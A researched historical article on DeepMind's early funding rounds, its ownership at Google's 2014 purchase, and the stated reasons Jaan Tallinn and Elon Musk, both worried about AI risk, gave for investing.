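# Investors worried about AI risk and the early funding of DeepMind, 2010–2014

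## DeepMind and its investors before the sale

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Outside investors funded the company until Google bought it in January 2014. Two of these investors, the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said they had invested because they feared the technology.

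The investors who worried about AI feared an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People with this fear think that a machine much more capable than its makers might escape their control. A risk-motivated investor is someone who funds a laboratory to build AGI mainly out of concern about these dangers, not for financial return. Whether such an investment does any good depends partly on who invested, when, and how large a share of the company they bought. Popular accounts of DeepMind often get these facts wrong.

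### The company and its aim

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and computer game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. Suleyman was a friend from his school years, and Legg, a New Zealander, met Hassabis at the university in 2009. The journalist Hal Hodson dates the founding to 15 November 2010 in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. Hassabis refused Hodson's requests for an interview, and most of the 25 people Hodson spoke to were anonymous, so readers cannot check some of the article's sources.

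Hassabis had described the research plan at a conference in San Francisco that August. He proposed to borrow the brain's general methods of handling information without copying its wiring. One school of AI researchers had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he thought the mind was too subtle for that. Another wanted to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to taking a computer apart to find out how Microsoft Excel works. In practice, DeepMind relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they succeed, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring rewards. By December 2013 the company had a program that learned to play old Atari games such as Breakout and Pong from the screen image, and it had about 75 employees, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind*.

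DeepMind had almost no revenue. Hassabis had sketched a plan to design games and fund the research from the proceeds, Hodson reports, but the company relied on its investors' money. In its 2013 accounts, DeepMind reported accumulated losses of £8.9m, up from £2.3m a year earlier, and £32.0m in the bank.

At least one founder, Legg, already shared the worry about the dangers of AGI that Tallinn and Musk later gave as their reason for buying shares. He helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, when few scientists took the subject seriously. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, covered theoretical models of machines far more intelligent than people and won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In June 2011, a few months after DeepMind's first large investment, he gave an interview about the risks of AI in which he treated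 human extinction as a serious possibility.

### The funding rounds

A start-up without revenue usually funds itself by selling new shares in successive rounds, called Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. Each round has its own share price, which normally rises if the company is doing well. New shares reduce the percentage of the company that existing holders own, an effect called dilution. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10% of it, but only 8% after the company sells 25 new shares to somebody else. Large investors often want representation on the board too. An investor director is a board member whom the investors appoint or who represents them.

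British companies must report their share issues, shareholders and directors to Companies House, the public registrar. DeepMind's filings are therefore better evidence about its funding rounds than anyone's recollection, although they do not record why people invested or always identify who invested in each round.

The Companies House filing list shows that DeepMind issued shares on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011), a yearly statement, lists 2,996,998 Series A shares as of 23 September, at £0.5714 each, or about £1.7m in total. The holders include entities of Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, Luke Nosek and Ken Howery. Tallinn and Musk are not among them.

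Hodson gives a slightly larger figure, a first raise of £2m to which Thiel contributed £1.4m. Both figures can be right. DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012), which run to September 2011, show £1.99m in the share premium account. This account holds what investors have paid above the face value of their shares, so it is effectively a running total of the money raised. The extra £0.3m probably came from shares outside Series A proper, perhaps those of December 2010.

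It is less clear who else took part. Timelines Wiki credits the February 2011 round to Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm associated with Li Ka-shing and Solina Chau. The trade news site MrWeb also named Horizons as an investor when Google bought the company, but did not specify a round. Horizons' participation in the Series A is plausible but unconfirmed.

The second round was more than eight times as large. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) lists 4,198,594 Series B shares at £3.5237 each, or about £14.8m. The company issued shares on 28 December 2011 and in January, February and March 2012, so the round probably closed in stages. The accounts support this amount, as the share premium account rose by about £14.7m between September 2011 and the end of 2012.

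The amount raised in the third round is inferred from DeepMind's accounts. DeepMind reported a share premium account of £41.4m at the end of 2013, up from £16.7m a year before, which means that investors put in about £24.7m during the year. Companies House lists share issues between March and December 2013. The timing fits a Series C, though some of the money may have come from smaller share sales alongside it.

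In 2025 Tallinn wrote that he had taken no part in DeepMind's Series A, and that his investment fund had joined in Series B and Series C and ended with about 1% of the company. He was correcting an account of a common kind: writers have often paired him with Thiel as though the two had funded DeepMind from the beginning, and some have called him a Series A investor. Tallinn was writing more than a decade after the events, but he had first-hand knowledge, his correction reduces his own role, and the filings are consistent with it. The 2011 list of holders does not include him, and DeepMind gave 23 December 2011 as the date he became a director, five days before the first share issue of that winter.

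Musk must also have bought after September 2011. The filings leave open whether he did so in Series B or Series C.

| Round | Date | Amount | Investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | Around February 2011 | About £1.7m in Series A shares; about £2m raised in all by September 2011 | Founders Fund (£1.4m from Thiel); Horizons Ventures unconfirmed | DeepMind, 2011 return; Hodson; Timelines Wiki |
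| Series B | Probably December 2011 to March 2012 | About £14.8m | Tallinn's fund, by his own account; possibly Musk | DeepMind, 2012 return; Companies House |
| Series C (inferred) | March to December 2013 | About £24.7m | Tallinn's fund, by his own account; possibly Musk | DeepMind, 2013 accounts; Companies House |

### Who owned DeepMind at the sale

DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2014), which covers the months after the purchase, lists 16,406,358 shares in total and records that Founders Fund III and Founders Fund IV transferred their holdings. Business Insider used the same return to work out what each large holder had owned when Google took over. Its findings survive in *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Pulse's republished version of the article. The percentages and values here are calculated from Business Insider's share counts and a price of $650m. The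 entry for Tallinn uses his own estimate of 1%.

| Holder | Shares | Stake | Value at $650m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178m |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136m |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34m |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29m |
| Elon Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20m |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | About 164,000 (implied) | About 1% | $6.5m |
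| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5m |

Other holders, presumably including Horizons Ventures, owned the remaining 38% or so. The article's headline could be misread, because Founders Fund owned more than any one founder but less than the three founders together, who had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%. The founders may also have held options.

DeepMind's board changed with its funding rounds. Nosek joined for Founders Fund in the spring of 2011. Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn became directors on 23 December 2011, and Bart Swanson joined on 11 June 2013. All six directors, including Hassabis, resigned on 24 January 2014, as DeepMind (2015) recorded in its accounts for the year of the sale.

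A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that "the founders always held a board majority". The number of directors does not support this. For most of 2011, the board consisted of one founder, Hassabis, and two other directors, Nosek and David Gammon. From June 2013, it had three founders and three other directors. The statement could still be true if the company's articles gave the founders' votes more weight.

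### The sale price and the returns

Google confirmed the purchase but declined to give details, so every published price comes from unofficial reports. At the time, MrWeb put the price between $400m and $500m, and other press reports said more than $500m. Hodson and Pulse both use $600m. Timelines Wiki gives £400m, equivalent to $650m at about $1.63 to the pound, so listing those two figures as separate estimates exaggerates the disagreement.

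The best sale price to use for calculating the investors' returns is £400m ($650m). Newspapers reported it in the first days after the announcement, and because it is in pounds, it can be compared directly with the share prices in DeepMind's filings. It is also the top of the reported range, so any error is likely to make the returns look too high.

At that price, Tallinn's 1% brought in about $6.5m (£4m). At MrWeb's lowest figure, it would have brought in $4m. The profit was smaller, since the fund had paid for its shares. The amount it paid is unknown, but the filings allow a rough estimate. One per cent of the company was about 164,000 shares, which would have cost about £580,000 at the Series B price. The fund probably paid more than that, because it bought part of its holding in Series C, almost certainly at a higher price.

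Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors earned a 5,000% return, which means getting back 51 times their original stake. That return cannot hold for every funding round, because investors who had paid very different prices sold to the same buyer at the same time. If the sale paid all shares equally, £400m divided by 16,406,358 shares comes to about £24.38 a share.

- A Series A investor had paid £0.5714 and got back about 43 times the money, a gain of roughly 4,200%.
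- A Series B investor had paid £3.5237 and got back about seven times the money, a gain of roughly 590%.
- A Series C investor did less well again. Series A, Series B and the founders' holdings account for all but 4.17 million of the shares. If the £24.7m of 2013 bought no more than those, the average price was at least £5.92 and the money grew about fourfold at most.

For a Series B investor to have gained 5,000%, Google would have had to pay about £2.9bn.

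The reported figure is therefore close to the truth for Series A investors but badly wrong for anyone who invested later, including Tallinn and Musk. Exchange rates may also partly explain it. Pulse converts $600m into £463m, using a rate of about $1.30 to the pound from after the sale. At £463m, a Series A share would have returned 49 times its cost, or nearly 5,000%. This explanation is only a guess, because Hodson does not show how he calculated the figure.

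Even Founders Fund cannot have made 5,000% on its whole holding. It ended with 4,490,487 shares, about 1.5 million more than DeepMind issued in the entire Series A. If the fund had bought every Series A share and paid the Series B price for the rest, it would have spent about £7m on a stake worth some £109m, or around 16 times its money. This was still a very good investment, and most of the gain came from buying early.

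### Which investors feared the technology

Tallinn and Musk are the only investors who were clearly motivated by AI risk, and the evidence for both is their own statements about their reasons. Together they held about 4% of DeepMind at the time of the sale. Both invested after Series A, when the company already had funding from a venture capital firm.

Hodson recounts that Thiel, whose money made up most of the first round, told an audience in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the technology arriving too late. That places him outside the group of investors worried about AI risk. Press reports of the sale give no reason for Horizons Ventures' investment, and venture capital firms usually invest to earn a return for the people whose money they manage. Smaller shareholders such as Hinton and the entrepreneur Scott Banister are harder to classify. Without a statement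 from the time, their shareholdings do not show whether they feared AI.

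## Why Jaan Tallinn invested

Tallinn had feared AI for more than two years before his fund bought any DeepMind shares. In interviews years after the sale to Google, he gave two reasons for investing in companies like DeepMind. A worried investor takes a place that an indifferent one might otherwise fill, and a shareholder can get to know the people building the technology and talk to them about its dangers. His fear is well documented from before the investment, but there is much less evidence from that time about why he thought buying shares would help.

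### How he came to fear AI

Tallinn was still working at Skype in 2007 or 2008, and wondering what to do next, when he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which gave Legg his thesis prize and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* in April 2026 that he had built software to make the roughly 1,000 essays easier to read. It put them in date order, added notes to the links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky.

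The two men talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), which describes Tallinn as a sceptic until then. He told Hsu that after the meeting he was sure he had to do something about the problem.

Tallinn said in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), a public conversation with Nathan Labenz, that he was persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement. An AI that could do AI research might improve its own design. The improved version would be better at research and could improve the design again, and its abilities might soon grow faster than people could respond. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this in 1965. Tallinn pictured a laboratory accident in which researchers working on a system that learns how to learn find they can no longer turn it off.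 By 2018 he also took slower and messier dangers seriously, such as machines that plan better than people but do not understand their own workings.

Tallinn tested the argument by looking for a good rebuttal. In February 2011, the Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area in search of one, had found none, and was now a donor. The institute was trying to impress GiveWell with the quality of its supporters, so it had a motive to present the story favorably.

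GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky then spoke to Tallinn. In Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Tallinn puts the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", meaning at least 10%. He compares himself to someone with a terminal disease who wants a cure and does not care whether the research also yields a product to sell. Both men edited the transcript, which is a paraphrase, so it is a considered statement of Tallinn's views and the best evidence of what he thought in the months before he invested.

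Tallinn was also warning about AI risk in public. On 30 August 2011 he spoke in Copenhagen at a conference held by FQXi, which supports research on the foundations of physics. An audience member described the talk the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). According to the post, Tallinn said he had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and he was afraid that it would wipe them out. The blogger thought such an AI was much further off. In February 2012, while DeepMind was still issuing its Series B shares, Tallinn gave a public lecture at the University of British Columbia. In the abstract, *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (2012), he started from the claim that human technology had overtaken evolution as the most powerful optimising process on Earth, then asked whether computers smarter than their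 creators could bring about a similar change.

### Whether DeepMind first alarmed him

Kahn (2020) gave a different account in the *Fortune* article *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*. He wrote that Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns", and thought the same was true of Musk. If Kahn were right, Tallinn would have invested for some other reason and become worried about AI risk only afterwards.

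The dates rule this out. DeepMind did not exist in March 2009. That date may come from Tallinn's own memory, but two documents from the time also contradict Kahn. The Singularity Institute was describing Tallinn as a supporter in February 2011, and Tallinn gave Karnofsky his double-digit estimate that May. He did not invest in DeepMind until December 2011 at the earliest.

Kahn interviewed Tallinn for the article but does not attribute this claim to him. In the same passage, Kahn calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI, which is also doubtful because Semafor reports that he offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research but put no money into the company. The first claim could still be partly right, since seeing DeepMind's work from the inside may have made the danger feel closer. Tallinn recalled in 2026 that some of the "crazy-sounding startups" of his early years in AI safety had made surprising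 progress.

### The displacement argument

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". He had given a much fuller explanation two years earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). Tallinn co-founded the institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, and its interviewer mostly asked him to clarify his points and did not challenge them. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument depends on five claims:

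1. People will try to build AGI whether or not a particular worried investor helps them.
2. The companies that try will find someone's money.
3. A company sells a limited number of shares in each round, so a worried investor who buys some leaves fewer for everyone else.
4. Worried investors will accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and many other investors will not or cannot.
5. At some point safety and profit will conflict, and the attitude of the shareholders will affect what the company does.

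If all five are true, the worried investor does not speed up the technology, because the company would have had the same amount of money anyway. The investment only gives the company somewhat better owners.

In 2011, Tallinn had reason to think that others would attempt AGI. He told Karnofsky that Google was working on it, and he quoted Moshe Looks, the head of Google's AGI effort, who had urged other developers to listen to Yudkowsky.

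DeepMind might not have found the money elsewhere. Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that critics of his investments assume the companies would otherwise have gone without funding, and "that's just not true". This was easy to believe about AI companies in 2021, but less so about DeepMind in 2011, when it had almost no revenue. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he described the typical pitch of an AGI company as a plan to do fundamental research and then turn the results into a commercial advantage, "which almost never works". If ordinary investors had agreed with him, they would have been slow to take his place. His argument doesn't show whether DeepMind had other offers.

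Tallinn said he asks himself what kind of money he is displacing on the "cap table", the list of who owns how much of a company. This question assumes that he is displacing some, which is true only if the company limits the shares it sells. Suppose a company wants £10m and has offers for all of it from investors who care only about profit. A worried investor then offers £1m. If the company still raises £10m, the worried investor displaces £1m of the others' money. But if the company decides to take £11m, the worried investor displaces nobody and gives it 10% more to spend on building AGI.

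Tallinn attributed the difference between investors to their legal position, not their character. The clients of venture capital firms, such as pension funds and banks, can sue if a firm knowingly gives up profit. Tallinn first said that the firms are "basically legally obliged" to maximise profit, then allowed that their partners can act otherwise at some personal risk. Founders Fund, already a shareholder when he arrived at DeepMind, is the kind of firm he had in mind. An "angel" investor, who invests their own money, is free to lose it. Tallinn acknowledged that plenty of angels want to get as rich as possible, but nobody can legally require them to try. His most modest claim was that using his own money left him free to give up profit.

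Tallinn's example of a conflict between profit and safety was a military contract that a company's founders want to turn down. Shareholders who can accept lower profits make it easier for the founders to refuse. The worried investor in this example only refrains from pushing the company towards profit, which does no good unless the founders have scruples of their own. Legg was clearly worried about the technology he was developing, and Tallinn said that he trusted founders more than investors because many people developing dangerous technology were worried about it themselves.

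Someone with 1% of the shares can decide a shareholder vote only if the other owners are almost evenly split, so the argument suits a group of worried investors much better than a single investor. Tallinn seems to have recognised this, since he said he also looked for co-investors who did not have to maximise profit, so that friendly shareholders would together own more of the company.

### The argument from access

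Tallinn's other reason for investing was to gain access to the people building AI. He joked to the Future of Life Institute that he invested in AI companies so that he could "hang around in their kitchens" and talk about the dangers of AI, and added that he had literally done so. He made some small investments just to have a "ticket" to these conversations. He saw himself as a connector between people who worried about AI and people who built it, because both groups trusted him.

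This argument also depends on three claims. AI developers must know too little about the danger, or Tallinn would have nothing to tell them. Owning shares must get him a hearing he could not have had otherwise. The people he talks to must be able to change what the company does. Tallinn had evidence for the first claim in 2011, when he told Karnofsky that the AI developers he had met were not necessarily aware of the problem. He said in 2021 that researchers were often more concerned than their bosses, and often smarter, but this supports the third claim only if the bosses listen to them.

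Access can also let an investor visit several laboratories and learn how fast the work is going. Tallinn described himself in 2021 as still gathering information and making contacts. He said in 2018 that humanity was working against an unknown deadline, and to someone who believes that, knowing the pace of the work is useful even if nobody at the company takes his advice.

Displacement and access can each work without the other. An investor who buys shares in a crowded round keeps them from somebody else, even if he never visits the office. A company that takes an investor's money on top of everyone else's, so that he displaces nobody, may be just as willing to let him see its work from the inside.

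The two arguments also support investing different amounts. Displacement does more good as the worried investors' share of the company grows, while a small investment may lead to nearly as much conversation as a large one. Tallinn made a similar distinction. He explained his small investments as tickets, and raised the question of what would have happened without him when he discussed the larger ones. He did not say whether DeepMind was one of the small investments or one of the larger ones.

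The investor would not control the company under either argument. Tallinn said in the 2026 recording with Hsu that he does not think he can make an AI company do something it does not want to do. At DeepMind he had a board seat as well as shares, which gave him a more formal way to be heard than a chat in the kitchen.

### What he said before and after investing

The dates of Tallinn's statements show how much of this reasoning he can be known to have had in mind when he invested.

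| What Tallinn said | When | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of people dying in an AGI disaster is at least 10% | May 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn |
| AI developers do not necessarily know about the danger | May 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn |
| The world needs many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not | May 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn |
| People will soon create an AI superior to themselves | August 2011 | *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* |
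| Investing gives a worried person access to the builders | April 2021 | Future of Life Institute |
| Investing displaces money that only seeks profit | April 2021 and April 2023 | Future of Life Institute; Semafor |

Tallinn's statements from 2011 establish that he was worried about AI when he invested, but not that this was why he invested, which he said only later. By then he had made money from a technology he called a threat to humanity, so he had an obvious interest in a good explanation. He also told the Future of Life Institute that people often asked him about the apparent contradiction, so he was practiced at answering. Still, he put the risk of an AGI disaster above 10%, so he probably considered that risk before buying shares in an AGI company.

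Tallinn came closest to giving a reason for investing in 2011, when he told Karnofsky that he knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how he counted, and wanted many more. He also said he expected important discoveries from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups more than from companies such as Facebook. DeepMind fitted both descriptions, and Legg shared Tallinn's worry about AI risk. Tallinn recalls knowing Hassabis since about 2011, so he may already have been thinking of DeepMind, though the transcript of the call does not mention it.

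If that was his reason, it differs from displacement. Someone who thinks DeepMind is one of the few careful groups in the field should want it to have more money than it would otherwise get, whereas the displacement argument works best if the company gets no extra money at all. Tallinn combined the two ideas in 2021, when he described supporting worried founders and replacing profit-seeking shareholders as parts of the same strategy.

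### The danger of funding a builder

To the objection that someone who fears a technology should not fund it, Tallinn replies that the company would have found the money elsewhere, so his investment adds nothing to the danger. This displacement argument holds only to the extent that his money replaced someone else's. Any part that came on top of the other investors' money helped to build AGI, and improved the ownership of the company only by diluting the other owners' shares. Tallinn would have to justify that part by what he achieved through access to the company, or by a belief that DeepMind was a safer builder than its rivals.

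He has admitted to doubts about this, though in connection with his later investment in Anthropic. Several OpenAI employees had left to start the company, which presented itself as more careful, and Tallinn led its first big funding round, of $124m. He told Semafor that it was "great to have this safety-focused thing", but that it was also "proliferation", because one more laboratory could intensify the competition and speed everything up. His usual reply is weaker for Anthropic than for DeepMind, where he was only a small investor, because a lead investor's commitment often persuades others to join a round.

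Before Tallinn invested in DeepMind, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, raised a related point with him on the 2011 call with Karnofsky. Tallinn had compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that they understood the bomb so poorly that their attempts to defuse it might be the steps most likely to set it off. He was talking about the Singularity Institute's research, but the warning applies more strongly to buying shares in a company that is trying to build AGI. Tallinn replied that the stakes were so high that "we should be doing everything we can". High stakes are a good reason to act only if the action is more likely to help than to harm, which Amodei had questioned.

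Even if Tallinn's investment completely displaced one from an indifferent investor, it would still carry some risk. Tallinn said in 2018 that he had used his reputation as a practical software engineer to get people to take unfamiliar arguments about AI seriously. The same reputation could help a company whose shares he bought. He told Hsu's podcast in 2026 that AI companies find it easier to hire talented people when their leaders acknowledge the danger, because the staff regard such leaders as more legitimate. A shareholder known for worrying about AI risk might have a similar effect. If so, Tallinn's investment could have helped DeepMind recruit researchers in a way that the indifferent investor's would not, even if it brought in no extra money.

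Tallinn now speaks about such effects with less confidence than he did in 2021. In the same 2026 recording, he said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere" in AI safety work, meaning that people can be much surer of having an effect than of whether it will be good or bad. He was talking about technical safety research, some of which had turned out to make AI systems more capable.

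## Why Elon Musk invested

Musk said he bought DeepMind shares to keep watch on the company's technology. Unlike Tallinn, he did not claim to be taking the place of an investor who cared only about profit. By most accounts, Musk became alarmed because Hassabis, who was courting rich investors, told him over lunch that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity.

### The lunch at SpaceX

The fullest account is *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 people. About two years after winning over Thiel, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, which had also invested in SpaceX. Hassabis got a tour of the SpaceX headquarters, and over lunch there Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied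 that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists and destroy them there. Musk, who had not considered this danger, was speechless.

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, dates the conference to 2012 and describes the conversation a little differently. Musk gave world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as reasons for going to Mars, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. In this version, AI is one more disaster that a Mars colony might help people survive, whereas in the New York Times version a colony would not protect them from AI.

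Musk gave his own account of the conversation in *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), part of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the laboratory he helped to found after the meeting. He recalls that Hassabis emphasised the dangers of AI when they spoke at the SpaceX factory in Hawthorne, California, and says that he grew more worried afterwards. His account of the meeting does not mention Mars or the shares he later bought.

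These accounts probably all come from the same two men, so their agreement proves little. Musk's complaint also repeats some of Isaacson's sentences about later events almost word for word. Stories about DeepMind also tend to get more dramatic when they are retold. In Vanity Fair's *Elon Musk takes on AI* (2017), Thiel recalls an investor who joked as he left a meeting that he ought to shoot Hassabis, because it was the last chance to save the human race. The complaint includes the same remark without indicating that it was a joke.

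The best support for the New York Times version is a remark Musk made nine years before the article appeared. In June 2014, a CNBC interviewer suggested that people could escape dangerous machines by going to Mars, and Musk answered that "the AI will chase us there pretty quickly". This is very close to what Hassabis is supposed to have told him. Musk said much the same that October in a public conversation with Isaacson, which Geier (2014) reported for *Fortune* in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*.

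However, Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*, a summary of a 2017 Vanity Fair article, lists AI among Musk's own reasons for settling other planets, because people would need a "bolt-hole" if it turned on them. If Musk already believed this when he met Hassabis, the story of his stunned silence is at least exaggerated, because he had thought about the danger before. If he came to believe it later, he had stopped accepting Hassabis's point at lunch. Musk says in his complaint that he has "long recognized" the threat from AGI, which is too vague to show which is true.

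### How much he invested, and when

Isaacson writes that Musk "promptly invested $5 million" after the conversation. Metz and colleagues describe the investment without giving an amount, so Isaacson is the only source for the figure, but readers can check it against the 505,051 shares that Musk's trust held when Google bought DeepMind.

Five million dollars divided by 505,051 shares is almost exactly $9.90 a share. At that price, the shares would have cost $5,000,004.90, and one share fewer would have cost slightly less than $5m. Only about one in 500 share counts of this size would fit a $5m order so closely at a price in whole cents. The match could still be a coincidence, especially as the known prices of DeepMind's earlier rounds are in pounds, but it is good evidence that Isaacson's figure is right.

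The price also helps date the purchase. At the Series B price of £3.5237, Musk's shares would have cost only about £1.8m, or $2.8m. At 2013 exchange rates, $9.90 was worth roughly £6.00 to £6.60, which fits the estimate that Series C investors paid at least £5.92 on average. Musk therefore probably bought most or all of his shares in 2013. DeepMind's share issues that year began in March, so "promptly" may mean anything from a few months to a year after the meeting. He could have bought sooner from an existing shareholder, but there is no account of this.

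If he did buy in 2013, his $5m grew to about $20m in less than a year.

### The reason he gave

Musk explained his investment on CNBC on 17 June 2014, five months after the sale. He said he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" and had not been trying to make a return (Weiss, *Elon Musk*, *Entrepreneur*, 18 June 2014). He thought AI might have a dangerous outcome and mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which a military computer system tries to wipe out humanity.

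Musk was more specific in 2017, when he told Vanity Fair that the investment "gave me more visibility into the rate at which things were improving". He thought progress was accelerating and that most people had no idea how fast it was. Scarola's *Elon Musk Invested in an A.I. Company Just to Keep Tabs on It* treated this as a revelation, although Musk had said nearly the same thing on television three years earlier.

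Musk made both statements after the sale, when he had made a large profit on a technology he was warning people about, so he had an obvious reason to say he had invested to keep watch on it. Tallinn's fear of AI is on record from before he invested, but there is no comparable record for Musk, whose public warnings about AI began in 2014.

Some evidence supports Musk's account. According to Metz and colleagues, he had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, and he broke it for DeepMind. He would have had less reason to make an exception if he were looking for an ordinary profit. He has also held the same position for a long time. In October 2014, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat, in remarks reproduced in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose advisory board he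 had already joined. In April 2026, he told a jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026).

Musk also said he invested in Vicarious, another AI company, to keep an eye on AI. He said this soon after buying the shares, while he still owned them, so it is better evidence of his motive than his remarks about DeepMind, which he made when he no longer owned its shares.

Musk may have had motives besides watching DeepMind, and his motives may soon have changed. Metz and colleagues write that he invested to be closer to the creation of the technology, which could reflect enthusiasm as easily as concern. By the end of 2013 he was trying to buy DeepMind himself to keep it from Google, which suggests he wanted to do more than watch.

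### What a shareholder could see

DeepMind was a private company, and outsiders could see little of it beyond its research papers and the accounts it filed at Companies House. The accounts appeared months after the period they covered, and showed how much money DeepMind had in the bank but not how well its programs were learning.

British law entitles small shareholders to the annual accounts and usually to a vote at general meetings, but not to research results or board papers. Investors can negotiate for regular reports when they buy their shares, but it is not clear whether Musk did. They learn most of what they know informally, when founders take their calls, show them demonstrations and sometimes admit what has failed. Someone who sees a program in March and again in September can judge how fast it is improving much better than someone who reads one finished paper, and Musk said he had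 learned about the rate of improvement.

Musk might have found this out without investing. Larry Page, the head of Google, watched DeepMind's program play Atari games before Google owned any of the company. Tallinn held about a third as many shares as Musk but could learn more about the company, because as a director he saw board papers. One reader of the CNBC interview wrote on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded, that they could not see how investing would help Musk keep an eye on AI. Their best guess was that companies might tell investors things they would not tell anyone else.

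Musk's stake did not give him early warning of the sale. Three people told Metz and colleagues that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. Musk and Isaacson both say that he heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013. If these accounts are right, both companies were already pursuing DeepMind when Musk became a shareholder, and he went months without knowing about the event there that would alarm him most, finding out only when a deal was close. Early approaches are easy to keep from someone with 3% of the shares, and he may have heard rumours that he never mentioned.

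### What the knowledge was worth

Information is useful only if it might change what someone does. Suppose a rich man thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is close to a dangerous breakthrough. He could spend $10m on a safety project that would do $50m worth of good if the breakthrough is close, and none if it is not. On average the project would do only $5m worth of good, so he keeps his money. If owning shares let him find out for certain, he would fund the project only if the breakthrough was close. That would produce a net benefit of $40m one time in ten, so the information is worth an average of $4m to him. It would be worth nothing if no such project existed, or if he would do the same thing whatever he learned.

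The CNBC interviewer, Kelly Evans, asked Musk which dangers he could actually do something about. He said he didn't know.

Musk could do very little inside DeepMind, because he was not a director and owned only 3.1% of the shares. He had more options outside the company than most people, because he was rich and famous and knew the heads of other technology companies. Isaacson reports that Musk explained the danger of AI to President Obama in May 2015 and suggested regulation, but none followed. Musk also helped found OpenAI that year.

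Little in these activities seems to have depended on what Musk had learned as a shareholder. His warnings in 2014 used general arguments that anyone could have made. That October, for example, he told Isaacson about a program designed to get rid of spam, which keeps improving itself until it decides to get rid of people because they are the source of the spam. Tallinn had worried about the same recursive self-improvement. The exception is Musk's claim that AI was improving faster than people realised. A shareholder was in a better position to know this, and it could have given him a reason to act sooner.

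Watching a company is also a weaker reason to invest in it than Tallinn's displacement argument would be if that argument worked, because an investor who only watches doesn't change the company. If his money adds to the total invested, he has to show that the information he gained was worth the extra AI research he funded. He can at least limit that research by buying only as many shares as he needs to get access. Musk's $5m, about an eighth of what DeepMind raised in 2013, was a large sum for that purpose.

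Tallinn's argument that investing gave him access is closer to Musk's, since both men wanted contact with the people building AI. But Tallinn hoped to tell developers about a danger they had overlooked, whereas Musk had learned of the danger from DeepMind itself.

Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after talking with Hassabis. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, Musk bragged to Page about his investment and may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind.

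### Objections in 2014

The harshest reply on LessWrong came from a reader who thought Musk's motives were irrelevant. The reader wrote that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, and that money from someone worried about safety has the same effects as any other money. This was a little unfair to DeepMind, where Legg, one of the founders, had taken the danger seriously for years. But his concern did not turn a program that plays Atari games into safety research, and the reader was right that Musk's good intentions did not change what his money funded.

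Other readers objected to Musk's *Terminator* reference because they thought the film encouraged people to imagine machines that hate their makers. Clever listeners, they thought, would find this unconvincing and conclude that there was nothing to fear. One admitted dismissing the whole subject for that reason until coming across a better argument. Another replied that Musk's point was about surprise, because he had said that the people who built the machines in the film did not expect the result. His spam example that October supports this more generous reading, since the program in it is only carrying out its task and does not hate anyone.

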